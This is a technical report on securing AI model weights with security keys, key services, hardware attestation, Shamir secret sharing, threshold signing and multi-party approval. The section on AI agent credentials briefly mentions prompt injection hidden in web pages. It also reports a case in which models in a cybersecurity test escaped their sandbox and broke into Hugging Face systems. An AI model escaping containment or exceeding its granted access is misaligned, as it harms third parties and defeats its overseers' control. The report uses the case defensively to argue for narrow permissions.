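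Size is the main practical difficulty. The chip in a security key has little memory, and a signature from ML-DSA-65, the middle of the scheme's three strengths, takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve signature. *The Qey* (2025) describes a project to build such a key from consumer hardware, which had to use a general-purpose processor because no specialised chips for ML-DSA were available. *Closing the last classical link in the quantum-safe chain* (Zdunkiewicz, 2026) describes fitting a hybrid scheme onto an existing security key with 256 kilobytes of memory. Cryptsoft, the company behind that work, presents the result as a proof of concept without FIDO2 certification.

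Standards for post-quantum signatures are further along. Musings on Digital Identity's *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (2026), a blog post by a participant in the standards work, reports that the internet's standards body has published the data formats for ML-DSA and that the latest FIDO2 server requirements recommend the algorithm. It also mentions prototype YubiKeys that make ML-DSA signatures. Yubico's *Future-proofing authentication* describes the company showing its post-quantum work at an industry conference. The remaining work is to update the software and distribute new devices. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems has to use quantum-resistant algorithms, which should push manufacturers to move faster.

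A laboratory can prepare its servers before it replaces staff hardware keys. In FIDO2 the server lists the signature methods it accepts, so it can add ML-DSA while staff still use their old keys, and each person can enrol a new key when it arrives. The server must then delete the old public keys. If it keeps accepting them as backups, an attacker who can break elliptic curves will be able to log in with them.

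## How can a token control the decryption of weights?

A secure login protects model weights only if a thief has to log in to get them. The protection is stronger when the decryption key depends on the token.

### A check that says yes, and a file that stays locked

In a software gate, a program checks the researcher's password and token, then releases the weights if both are valid. The check produces only a yes or a no. The token therefore doesn't protect the weights from an attacker who controls the program and can change that result, or from one who controls the storage system and can copy the file without going through the check.

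A cryptographic gate keeps the weights encrypted, and no computer can get the decryption key without the right factors. An attacker who bypasses the check gets only terabytes of encrypted data.

Encrypting the weights doesn't by itself create a cryptographic gate. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists role-based access to weights and hardware-based encryption as separate controls. A laboratory could adopt both and still have only a software gate if the program that checks roles can also fetch the key at any time.

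Password managers have had the same weakness. *Multi-Factor Key Derivation Function (MFKDF)* (Nair and Song, 2022) explains that these products typically encrypt a customer's secrets with a key computed from her master password, but check her second factor only at login. A thief who steals the company's database doesn't need to log in, so he only has to guess the password.

### From the data key to the machine

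In a typical cryptographic gate, the laboratory encrypts the checkpoint with a data key and stores that key beside the file, wrapped under a second key. This wrapping key never leaves a hardware security module, which may be part of a larger key service. The researcher's request for last night's checkpoint then takes three steps:

1. The researcher asks to run a test. The key service checks its policy, which lists who may use the checkpoint, on which machines and for what purpose, and verifies a fresh signature from her security key.

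2. The key service issues a credential that names the checkpoint and the test, and expires after perhaps ten minutes.

3. The machine assigned to the test presents this credential and proves its own identity. The key service unwraps the data key and sends it in a form that only that machine can read.

The key service can tie the researcher's signature to one request. It hashes a description of the request together with a random number and uses the result as the challenge for her security key. Her signature then cannot authorize a request for any other checkpoint or destination.

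The key service also has to verify the signature itself. If the login server verifies it and just reports that the user passed, an attacker who controls the login server can send the same report. For the same reason, the login server's administrators shouldn't be able to change the public keys that the key service relies on.

With two layers of keys, the laboratory can replace the wrapping key by re-encrypting the 32-byte data key instead of two terabytes of weights. But if a data key leaks, the laboratory has to re-encrypt the whole file, and any encrypted copy that a thief already has becomes readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, therefore advises against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. It also warns that weights can exceed the size limits of common encryption methods.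 AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one pass, so a two-terabyte checkpoint needs at least 30 passes.

### Computing the key from the factors

A laboratory can also do without the key service and let the researcher's own computer calculate the wrapping key from her factors. This suits files that one person opens occasionally, such as an offline backup.

A computer can turn a password into a key with a slow hash, which combines the password with a random value called a salt and hashes the result many times. Nair and Song give the example of the password manager LastPass, which used 100,000 rounds. The owner barely notices the delay, but a thief has to repeat the work for every guess. Newer functions such as Argon2 also need a lot of memory, which makes guessing on specialised chips expensive. By one estimate, finding a password with 56 bits of randomness, which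 is more than most people's passwords have, would cost $10 million with an older slow hash and $210 billion with one that also needs a lot of memory.

A security key can contribute a much stronger secret, though not through its login signatures. Roberts, Nair and Song (2025), in *Wrangling Entropy*, point out that these differ each time, whereas an encryption key has to stay the same. They use a FIDO2 feature called the PRF extension instead, known as hmac-secret in the messages between the computer and the device. The security key holds an extra secret for each account. The website sends a salt, and the device returns

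output = HMAC-SHA-256(secret, salt)

The token's output is 32 bytes and always the same for the same salt. The computer can combine it with a slow hash of a password to make a wrapping key that requires both factors. As with login signatures, a phishing page can't obtain the output. The token also keeps separate secrets for requests with and without a PIN, so someone who finds the token but doesn't know the PIN gets the wrong output.

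The researcher's spare security key has a different secret, so the laboratory has to wrap the data key once for each device. If she loses both, the file can't be decrypted unless someone else can unwrap the data key.

Malware that records the PRF output can use it to unwrap the data key again without the device, whereas a recorded signature can't be reused. The computer can limit this risk by choosing a new salt and rewrapping the data key after each use, but that doesn't help if the thief already has the old wrapped copy.

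Many smart cards can decrypt as well as sign. The laboratory encrypts the data key with the card's public key. To open the file, the researcher inserts the card and enters her PIN, and the card recovers the data key using a private key that never leaves it. But common cards rely on RSA or elliptic curves, so a quantum computer could eventually decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted data key. The PRF extension avoids this risk because it uses only hashing.

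With either device, the data key ends up in the memory of the researcher's computer, where malware can copy it. That is a good reason to send the key only to a protected server.

### Why a changing code makes a poor key

Code tokens are harder to use for encryption because their codes keep changing. Nair and Song's MFKDF handles this by storing the difference between each code and a fixed secret number. The TOTP standard's test codes show how this works if the secret number is 604118.

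| Time step | Code on the token | Stored difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 287082 | 317036 | 604118 |
| 2 | 359152 | 244966 | 604118 |

The user's computer adds the current code to the stored difference, drops any digit beyond the sixth, and gets the same secret number every time. It then feeds this number and the password into a slow hash to produce the final key. MFKDF also stores the token's seed, encrypted under the final key, so that the computer can calculate differences for future codes. Nair and Song suggest storing 86,400 differences, enough for a user to go 30 days between logins. They intended all this stored data to be safe for anyone to read.

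Requiring a six-digit number as an extra factor multiplies the number of possible guesses by a million. Suppose a thief knows that a password is one of a million likely choices, and each guess takes a tenth of a second on one processor core. With 1,000 cores, he can try them all in 100 seconds. If he also has to guess the six-digit number, trying every combination takes about three years.

Scarlata, Backendal and Haller showed in *MFKDF* that seeing a single code is enough to remove this protection. Someone who sees 287082 and looks up the stored difference can work out 604118, which cuts the search back to 100 seconds. An ordinary login would reject the code within minutes, but this attack works even if the code expired months ago. The code is therefore like a short password that the user repeatedly exposes. Nair and Song agreed that this attack was unavoidable. The key has to be the same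 every time, so the changing codes have to lead to something fixed.

Scarlata and her colleagues found other flaws that were easier to repair:

- Nair and Song's software encrypted the token's seed by XOR, which combines two strings of bits in a way that anyone can reverse with either one. A thief who had the seed could combine it with the stored data and get the final key without the password. A stolen seed database would have been even more damaging than it was for RSA's customers.

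- The stored data included the length of the key, and nothing protected it from changes. A malicious server could set the length to four bytes, guess the resulting key, then set it to eight and guess the rest. With some slow hashes, it could recover a 32-byte key in about 34 billion guesses, instead of 2^256.

- In a version that needed any three of four factors, the server could quietly change the number to two. The change took effect when the user next replaced a factor.

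The slight unevenness of six-digit codes also leaks information about the secret number, but exploiting this leak isn't practical. In simulations with a billion stored differences, which would cover about 950 years of codes, the right number still ranked only about 10,700th on the attacker's list.

Roberts and colleagues repaired these flaws in a new version, MFKDF2. It uses a fixed slow hash and key length, replaces XOR with AES, and gives each factor its own salt. It also adds a tag computed with the final key, so the user's computer can detect changes to the stored data. Scarlata and colleagues had warned that such a check is circular, because the computer must use the data before it has the key to verify it. Fixing the hash and key length removes the settings that a malicious server could abuse before the check.

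MFKDF2 offers an optional online service to address the problem of old codes. The stored differences then also depend on a second series of codes, which only the service can compute and which it releases only at the right time. An old code is useless unless the thief also queried the service when that code was current. This fix seems sound, but it brings back an online server that must be working and trustworthy. A laboratory with a key service already has such a server, so it can check each code there and discard it, or better, use security keys and avoid codes altogether.

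### Machines that load weights with nobody there

Servers that restart unattended need another way to get the data key. If a laboratory stores a password on a server for this purpose, anyone who copies that password can pose as the server.

Many companies run their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops programs across many machines. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how these programs usually get their secrets. Each program presents a service account, which is a name with a credential attached, and a broker returns the secrets the policy allows for that name. The broker relies on Kubernetes' control software to give each program the right name. An attacker who controls that software can start his own program under an approved name and receive the key.

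Confidential computing gives a machine a better way to identify itself. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment, an area of encrypted memory that even the operating system can't read. It also measures the software loaded there by computing a hash, which changes if anyone changes the software. The hardware then signs the measurement with a private key designed never to leave it, much as a security key signs a login. This process, called attestation, lets the key service verify that the hardware is real and which software is running.

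In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a machine gets the data key in four steps:

1. The key service holds the wrapping key.

2. The protected program opens an encrypted connection to the key service.

3. The program sends its attestation, which includes a temporary public key created for this exchange.

4. The key service checks the attestation, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.

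The temporary public key prevents a relay attack. An attacker can pass along a genuine attestation from an approved machine, but the reply is readable only inside that machine.

AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, can attest to their own state and receive encrypted data. The laboratory has to attach GPUs without these features to the protected area of the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second setup isn't fully secure, because the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted.

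#### What attestation leaves open

An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the laboratory approves a program that can export weights, any machine running it will pass the check and can export them. An attacker who breaks into the system that builds the program may get his own code approved. Several parties can partly defend against this by building the program separately from the same source code and comparing the results. If the key service still accepts an old version with a known flaw, an attacker can also start that version, break into it and collect the weights.

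The hardware's makers also have to be trustworthy. According to the AI company Cohere's *Security Model*, customers using one of its products must trust the main processor, the NVIDIA GPU, the firmware of both, and an attestation service run by Intel. Cohere doesn't claim that the product stops someone who probes the chips directly or measures their power use, as a foreign intelligence agency with access to the data centre might.

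Large companies are nevertheless moving in this direction. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to models that serve customers. They also say that there is no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers, and that managing keys at this scale remains difficult. NVIDIA has published a design for running proprietary models on customers' premises. In this design, the model arrives encrypted, and a key service releases the key only after checking the hardware and software.

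#### Where to put the key service

Even with good attestation, someone has to control the policy that determines which software may have the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the key service.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Often supports attested machines already | The provider, or a stolen administrator account, can get around the policy |
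| A separate machine that the laboratory owns | Cloud administrators can't edit its policy | The laboratory has to build it securely and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the trusted execution environment | The wrapping key never leaves protected memory | Some environments have no permanent storage, so a restart can destroy the key |

Who controls use of the decryption key matters more than the strength of the encryption. With a key service, access depends on who the policy permits to use the key rather than on who knows it. If one administrator can edit that policy, the weights are encrypted but access to them still depends on a software check.

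### A working example from September 2026

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing keys in this way. It is for AI developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that the key service must require. Both the model's developer and the organisation that runs the key service sign it.

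Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange. The protected program requests a single-use challenge. The processor then produces an attestation that covers the challenge, the measurement of the program and a temporary public key, and the GPU does the same if the policy requires it. The key service checks the signatures, the certificates and their revocation status, then encrypts the data key so that only that program can decrypt it. If any check fails, the service sends no key.

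OPAQUE's Imran Siddique tested the policy check in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The software released a key when he sent the approved measurement. It refused when he sent one representing a modified program, because that measurement wasn't on the list. The key was a placeholder and the attestations were artificial, so the demonstration tested only the software's logic.

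The same is true of the public test suite, whose 91 tests use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks for GPUs. OPAQUE also says it ran the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that the design works on real equipment, but a laboratory would have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use.

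The standard also provides a way to withdraw access. The program must renew its permission at set intervals, and if it fails to, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key from memory. Agentic AI Foundation notes that the reference software can't show that a production machine has erased anything, and that these renewals need a suitable clock. A customer who could stop the clock might keep the model running.

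OPAQUE concedes a more serious limit, which is that an attacker who extracts the signing key from a chip can forge attestations that look the same as real ones. Researchers have already demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing hardware. The attacker could buy a chip of the right type, take as long as he needs to extract its key, and use it to request the weights from anywhere. A laboratory can make this harder by accepting attestations only from individual chips it has registered. The attacker then has to attack a chip in the laboratory's data centre, or a registered chip that the laboratory has lost track of.

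### Decisions that still need a person

If 1,000 servers each restart once a week, they load weights about 140 times a day. Staff who had to approve every load would soon approve them all without looking. Attestation can handle this routine work, and the laboratory can require people and their tokens for rarer decisions:

- Export. Any request to write decrypted weights outside the protected environment should need a signature for that file and destination.

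- New locations. Someone should approve each new data centre, cloud account or customer before its machines can receive a key.

- Policy changes. Adding an approved measurement gives the new software access to the weights, so it deserves the same care as an export. Removing an old version should be quick and easy.

- Interactive access. A researcher who can type commands on a machine with decrypted weights can probably copy them. She should have to ask for a session with a stated purpose and a time limit.

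These requests should be infrequent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a well-designed loading program can work with many models and might seldom need changes. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs the weights. This would suit a checkpoint that researchers test once a week, but not a model that serves customers all day.

The key service should verify the approvers' signatures, just as it verifies the researcher's. Otherwise an attacker who controls the approval website can invent approvals.

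### Credentials for AI agents

A researcher may ask an AI agent to run 40 tests on the checkpoint overnight. The easiest way is to let the agent use her logged-in browser, but this would give it all her permissions. The agent could then misuse any of them, either by mistake or by following an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page.

The agent should have its own credential, which names both the agent and the researcher responsible for it. In this case the credential could allow 40 tests of one checkpoint and expire at eight the next morning. It shouldn't allow the agent to download weights, approve requests, change policies or create credentials with wider permissions. Someone who steals the credential can then run some tests but can't take the weights. The researcher signs with her security key when she creates the credential, and should unplug the key before the agent starts.

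The systems that receive the agent's requests have to enforce these limits, because the agent may not follow its instructions. An August announcement by OPAQUE (2026) describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards for the test. A credential with narrow permissions limits the damage an escaped agent can do.

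The tools for this are new. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for AI agents as the third most important security priority. Agent Manifest, which OPAQUE (2026) released in June, lets an organisation check what an agent is, which resources it may use and who approved it. This could help a key service tell an approved agent from an altered one. An approved agent can still make bad requests, so it also needs the limits.

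### What a stolen administrator account obtains

Suppose a thief wants the researcher's checkpoint and takes over the account of an administrator who runs the laboratory's cloud systems. He has a live session, so he doesn't need the administrator's token.

| How the laboratory protects the checkpoint | What the thief gets |
|---|---|
| A login check in front of unencrypted weights | Readable weights, copied from storage |
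| Encryption, with a key policy the administrator can edit | Readable weights, after one change to the policy |
| Encryption under a key from the researcher's own token | Encrypted weights, or readable ones if she opens them on a machine he controls |
| Encryption, with keys only for attested machines and a policy the administrator can't edit | Encrypted weights, and perhaps some use of the running model |

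If the system checks the researcher's token only at login, a thief can bypass the check by giving himself permission to read the storage system and copying the weights file.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a thief could exploit an editable policy in Amazon's cloud. The thief finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, adds himself to the list of permitted users and decrypts the file. An alert on policy changes may come too late, because he can copy the encrypted weights slowly over several weeks and edit the policy only when all he still needs is a 32-byte key.

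If the key that decrypts a checkpoint comes from a researcher's own token, a thief has to wait for her to use the token. If she decrypts the checkpoint on a server that the thief administers, he can read the weights from the server's memory.

If the key service releases the key only to attested machines, and the administrator can't edit the service's policy, the thief can still shut down servers, and he may be able to start the approved program and send questions to the model. But the program has no way to export the weights, and if he changes it, the key service won't send the key. He can also keep the encrypted file in case someone later finds a flaw in the program, the hardware or the encryption.

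The thief's next target would be whoever can change the key service's policy. If one person can change it alone, a thief who gets that person's security key and PIN can approve his own software and obtain the weights.

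## How can the weights be protected when any one secret, person or supplier may fail?

A laboratory that requires a security key for every sensitive request may still have a single point of failure, such as one administrator, supplier or machine whose compromise alone would expose the weights. The laboratory can remove such points by dividing the power to decrypt, so that a thief has to compromise several people or machines.

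### Where one failure opens everything

To find single points of failure, staff can go through the login and key systems one component at a time and ask what an attacker who controlled only that component could do.

| Component | What the attacker could do | A way to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Seed store | Compute the codes of everyone with a code token, as after the RSA breach | Use security keys, or divide each code between two servers |
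| Identity provider, the service that handles logins for other systems | Log in as anyone | Have the key service check each person's signature itself |
| Key service administrator | Approve his own software and receive the key | Require several people to sign policy changes |
| Token maker | Ship tokens with predictable private keys | Require tokens from more than one maker |
| Recovery desk | Enrol his own token in a researcher's name | Require a second person and a delay |
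| Backup of the wrapping key | Decrypt every file that the key protects | Divide the backup into shares |

Some of these components are connected. If one help-desk worker can replace the tokens of both people who approve exports, that worker can give both approvals. An administrator who can add approvers can do the same. The inventory should therefore record who can change each safeguard as well as who can pass it.

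### Dividing a key into shares

Eleven scientists want to keep their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for each group of five that must be kept out, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir (1979) began *How to Share a Secret* with this puzzle and used arithmetic in place of the padlocks.

Shamir's method divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it and k − 1 reveal nothing. When k is 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. It takes two points to determine the line, so no holder can work out the secret alone.

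Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 17.

1. Whoever divides the secret picks a random slope, here 5, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17).

2. The three holders receive the points (1, 12), (2, 0) and (3, 5). The middle one is 0 because 7 + 10 is exactly 17.

3. The holders of (1, 12) and (3, 5) meet. Between their points the line goes from 12 to 5, a change of −7, which is the same as 10 mod 17. It takes two steps to do so, so the slope is 5.

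4. They go back one step from x = 1 to x = 0. The secret is 12 − 5 = 7.

A thief who has only the point (1, 12) learns nothing about the secret. It could be 7 with a slope of 5, or 3 with a slope of 9, and each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Because the slope was chosen at random, all 17 are equally likely, and no amount of computing power will help him find the right one.

To require three holders, the method uses a curve with an x² term, and each additional required holder adds another term. A real 256-bit key needs a prime slightly larger than 2^256 instead of 17. Each share is then about as long as the key, so it fits on a smart card.

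Shamir also suggested giving important people more shares. A company president with three shares could then sign alone, while an ordinary executive would need two colleagues. For model weights this would be a mistake, because it would make the president a single point of failure.

### Using a key without rebuilding it

Shamir's example was a device for signing company cheques. Three executives insert cards holding their shares of the signing key, and the device rebuilds the key, uses it and destroys it. Shamir noted that the device doesn't need to be guarded against inspection, since it stores no secret. But it briefly holds the whole key each time it signs, so an attacker who alters its software can copy the key and then sign cheques without the executives.

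In a threshold scheme, as NIST (2025) defines it, several parties carry out an operation such as signing or decryption together while the key stays divided among them, so the key never has to be reassembled for use.

Let the wrapping key be a secret number s, and let g be a public number. The laboratory publishes g^s. To wrap a data key, a computer picks a random number r, encrypts the data key under a hash of (g^s)^r, and stores C = g^r beside the file. Unwrapping the data key requires C^s, which equals (g^s)^r.

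The shares from the earlier example can produce C^s without anyone learning that s is 7. If C is 64 and we keep only remainders after division by 103, the powers of C repeat every 17 steps, which matches the arithmetic of the shares.

1. The holder of (1, 12) computes 64^12 and gets 72.

2. The holder of (3, 5) computes 64^5 and gets 93.

3. The machine that needs the data key raises these results to the powers 10 and 8, which depend only on which holders took part, and multiplies them. The answer is 34.

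Someone who knew the secret would get the same answer, because 64^7 is also 34. The powers 10 and 8 work because 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 17. Anyone could find the secret in this example by trial and error, but that search is impractical for an ordinary computer with the much larger numbers used in practice.

A laboratory could split the wrapping key into shares held by five hardware security modules and require any three of them to use it. Each module would independently check the researcher's signature and the machine's attestation, then encrypt its result so that only the attested machine could read it. An attacker who controlled two modules would learn nothing about the key.

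The data key has to appear in the attested machine's memory anyway, so for a single file the laboratory could split that key with Shamir's method and let the machine rebuild it. Threshold decryption is worth the extra trouble for a wrapping key, which may open many files over several years. However, the version described above relies on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. Shamir's method avoids this weakness, although the laboratory would still need quantum-resistant encryption to send the shares.

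#### Signing together

Threshold signing suits the key service's policy. The modules can refuse any new policy that doesn't carry a signature from a particular private key, and no single machine has to hold that key. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a way to do this with Schnorr signatures, whose main calculation is

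z = k + c × d

Here d is the private key, k is a fresh secret number and c is a hash that covers the message. The formula contains only addition and multiplication by a public number, so each holder can calculate a part from its own share and anyone can add up the parts. The elliptic-curve signatures in most security keys divide by k, which makes the calculation much harder to split among holders.

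In the first round of FROST, the holders exchange public values derived from fresh secret numbers, and in the second they return their parts of the signature. The parts add up to an ordinary signature that anyone can check with one public key. The method, as Connolly and colleagues describe it, needs only a hash function and a suitable mathematical group, so it adds no unusual assumptions.

The finished signature doesn't show which holders took part. That is fine when the holders are machines, but when people approve an export, the laboratory will want to know who they were. Separate signatures from named employees' security keys are better for this, and they work with the keys on sale now.

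Standards for threshold cryptography are still at an early stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited designers to submit schemes as reference material, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for the third round, in September and October 2026. One candidate, Mithril, is a threshold version of the post-quantum signature ML-DSA (PQShield, *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*). A laboratory that wants both threshold signing and resistance to quantum computers would be an early adopter.

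### Dividing the login check

Two login servers can also split the job of checking a password, so that neither server alone has enough information to guess it. *A New Two-Server Approach for Authentication with Short Secrets* (Brainard, Juels and colleagues, 2003), written by four RSA researchers, describes a way to do this.

When a user registers, her computer hashes the password to a number, adds a random number, and sends the sum to Blue and the random number to Red. At each login it does the same with a new random number. In this small example the hashed password is 9, the random numbers are 5 and 11, and the arithmetic is again mod 17.

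| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Stored at registration | 9 + 5 = 14 | 5 |
| Received at login | 9 + 11 = 3 | 11 |
| Stored value minus received value | 11 | 11 |

The differences match because the password has cancelled out. If the user had typed a password that hashes to 4, Blue would have received 15 and calculated 16, while Red would still have 11.

The servers can't safely show each other these differences. An attacker who controlled Blue could submit a wrong password, compare the results and work out the hash of the right one, then test as many guesses against it as he liked. The servers therefore use an exchange that reveals only whether the numbers are equal. Brainard and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls one server can do little better than guess passwords through the login page, where the other server can lock the account after, say, three failures. Their prototype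 checked about ten passwords a second on two 500-megahertz computers.

The scheme has practical limits:

- Blue sends the user the program that divides her password. If an attacker takes over Blue, he can send a program that simply steals the password. Installing the program on staff computers in advance avoids this.

- Messages for Red pass through Blue in encrypted form, so a dishonest Blue could replay an old login. The researchers added a counter that lets Red reject it.

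- If either server stops working, nobody can log in. Each therefore needs a duplicate, which has to be as well protected as the original.

The result of the check must also depend on both servers, not on a report from Blue alone. Brainard and colleagues propose that each server release a share of a decryption key after a successful login, or that both sign a statement that the user has passed.

RSA turned the idea into a product called Distributed Credential Protection, launched in London in 2012 (Help Net Security, *RSA helps thwart smash-and-grab credential theft*, 2012). The product stored a random 256-bit string on one server and the password, scrambled with that string, on another. A product manager told GCN (2012) that RSA had revived the scheme about 18 months earlier, which would be around the time of RSA's own breach. He said that two years before, customers had not believed break-ins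 were a fact of life.

The product protected passwords. A standard time-based code is harder to split between servers because a server has to hash the whole seed with the time. A laboratory that could order custom tokens might put two seeds in each. The token would compute a code from each seed and display the last six digits of their sum. If the codes were 287082 and 359152, it would display 646234. One server would subtract its own code and pass 359152 to the other, which would compare it with its own code. A thief with one server's seeds would still have to guess the other six-digit code, but could relay a complete code, as with T/Key.

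### Replacing shares before a thief has enough

Splitting a secret into shares only slows down a thief who can copy them one at a time over several years. *Proactive Secret Sharing*, a 1995 paper by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, describes a remedy in which the holders regularly replace all their shares without changing the secret.

They do this by adding a random line that passes through zero at x = 0. Suppose the holders of the earlier shares add 3x:

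| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Any two new shares still give 7. But a thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one gets a line with a slope of 1 and the wrong secret, 11. In the full method, every server contributes its own random line or curve, so no single server knows the total change. The servers can also rebuild one server's lost share without revealing it to the others.

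The thief now has to get enough shares between one refresh and the next. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years, where weekly refreshes cut his time from five years to one week. As a made-up example, suppose he needs three of five shares and has a 1 percent chance each week of breaking into any given server. His chance of getting the secret within five years is 99.6 percent without refreshes and about 0.26 percent with weekly refreshes.

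That calculation assumes that the laboratory removes the attacker from each server every week, for example by reinstalling its software. If he stays, he can read the new share. Each server must also erase its old share, including any copy in a backup, because he could rebuild the key from three backups from the same week, even after later refreshes.

Refreshing also helps when someone leaves the company. The remaining holders make new shares and don't give the leaver one, so any copy the leaver kept stops working. But if a thief has already collected enough shares from one period, a refresh comes too late and the laboratory needs a new key.

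RSA's product could refresh its two servers at any time, which GCN said would make stolen data useless if a refresh took place between two break-ins. That is plausible, but in 2015 Camenisch, Enderlein and Neven noted in *Two-Server Password-Authenticated Secret Sharing UC-Secure Against Transient Corruptions* that the underlying research papers didn't describe the feature and that they knew of no proof of its security, so customers had to rely on RSA's account of how it worked. They designed their own protocol, with a proof that covers break-ins at any time. To defeat it, an attacker has to control both servers at once, or one after the other with no refresh in between. They estimated that the protocol takes less than a tenth of a second of computing per participant, so computing time is no reason to leave refreshing out.

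### Making several people agree

Five key modules will all answer a request that looks valid, even if it came from one dishonest researcher. Multi-party authorization adds a rule that two or more authenticated people must approve a sensitive action. An export of decrypted weights might work as follows:

1. The researcher writes a request and signs it with her security key.

2. The system chooses two approvers from a list. She can't choose them herself, and neither of them reports to her.

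3. Each approver reads the request on a separate computer and signs a hash of it with a separate security key.

4. Each key module checks that the signatures cover the same request and come from three different people. Only then does it contribute its part of the decryption.

The same number of people must approve any change to the rule, such as adding an approver or lowering the threshold. RAND warns about other ways to bypass multi-party approval of sensitive code, including a "force submit" feature and direct access to the files.

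#### What an approver needs to see

An approver should see the exact file, where it is going, who asked for it, why, and when the permission expires, because a request number alone isn't enough to make a decision. For a policy change, the approver needs to see which software the change would allow and how it differs from the version now in use.

The approver's screen also has to be trustworthy. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although its wallet required signatures from several people. The thieves had altered the web page that the signers used to check transactions, so the signers saw a routine transfer while their hardware devices signed a different transaction. Adding more signers who looked at the same page wouldn't have helped.

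A laboratory can reduce this risk by installing the approval program on each approver's computer instead of loading it from a website. The program should compute the hash from the text it displays. Ideally, the two approvers would use programs built by different teams, so that altering one program wouldn't be enough to deceive them both.

#### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose an approver handles 20 requests a day, and one in 10,000 is malicious. The approver will see a malicious request about once every two working years. Because all the other requests are harmless, approvers will learn to expect that, and few will probably keep reading carefully.

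A second approver may not help much if they can see what the first decided. Two people who each independently notice half of the bad requests will together notice 75 percent, but only 50 percent if the second signs whatever the first has signed. The system should therefore hide each person's decision until both have decided.

The most useful remedy is to ask people for approval less often, which is another reason to leave routine loads to attestation. Staff can also send occasional false requests and count how many the approvers refuse. An approver who refuses a real request should face no penalty, even if it came from an executive. The laboratory can also change the pairs of approvers regularly. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft standard requires two people for critical operations on weights, repeat NIST's advice to consider rotating the duty to guard against collusion.

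A delay gives other people a chance to notice what the approvers missed. At SL4, RAND recommends at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of a change to the code that gives access to the weights, so an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. Urgent work will sometimes have to wait, but a laboratory can let one person stop an export immediately even if it requires several people to start one.

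### A quorum that has worked since 2010

The best-known token quorum protects the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. These signatures form a chain that leads back to a single root key. ICANN, which coordinates the system, keeps that key in hardware security modules at two sites, in Virginia and California.

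About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the working keys for a coming three-month period. Each site has seven volunteers from outside ICANN, called crypto officers. Each officer holds a metal key to a deposit box in the site's safe, and the box contains a smart card. Operating the module requires cards from three of the seven. ICANN's staff control the doors and safes, so neither group can operate the module alone. Everyone follows a published script, and ICANN streams the ceremony online.

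The ceremonies have continued despite disruptions. In February 2020 a faulty lock delayed one by four days, until a locksmith drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling. Several sent their box keys to ICANN, whose staff opened the boxes and signed nine months of working keys in one session. During that session, ICANN alone held enough cards to use the root key. Remote witnesses could have objected, but they could not have withheld a card as a volunteer in the room could.

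A laboratory should expect similar pressure to relax its quorum and decide in advance what changes it will accept. It could let approvers take part from a nearby office, or appoint substitutes who already have tokens. ICANN's ceremony suits rare operations far better than daily ones. A laboratory could hold one to create a wrapping key or replace the policy that governs it, but not to load a checkpoint. It would also have to rely on internal witnesses, since it could hardly stream the event.

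### The flaw that all the holders share

Suppose a laboratory requires three of five holders, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising each one. If these chances are independent, he gets at least three with probability

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 percent. The terms cover exactly three, exactly four and all five holders. Now add a 1 percent chance that all five use a token with the same exploitable flaw:

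0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011

The risk rises to about 1.1 percent, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Requiring four holders instead of three would lower it only to about 1.0 percent, because adding holders gives very little protection against a weakness they all share.

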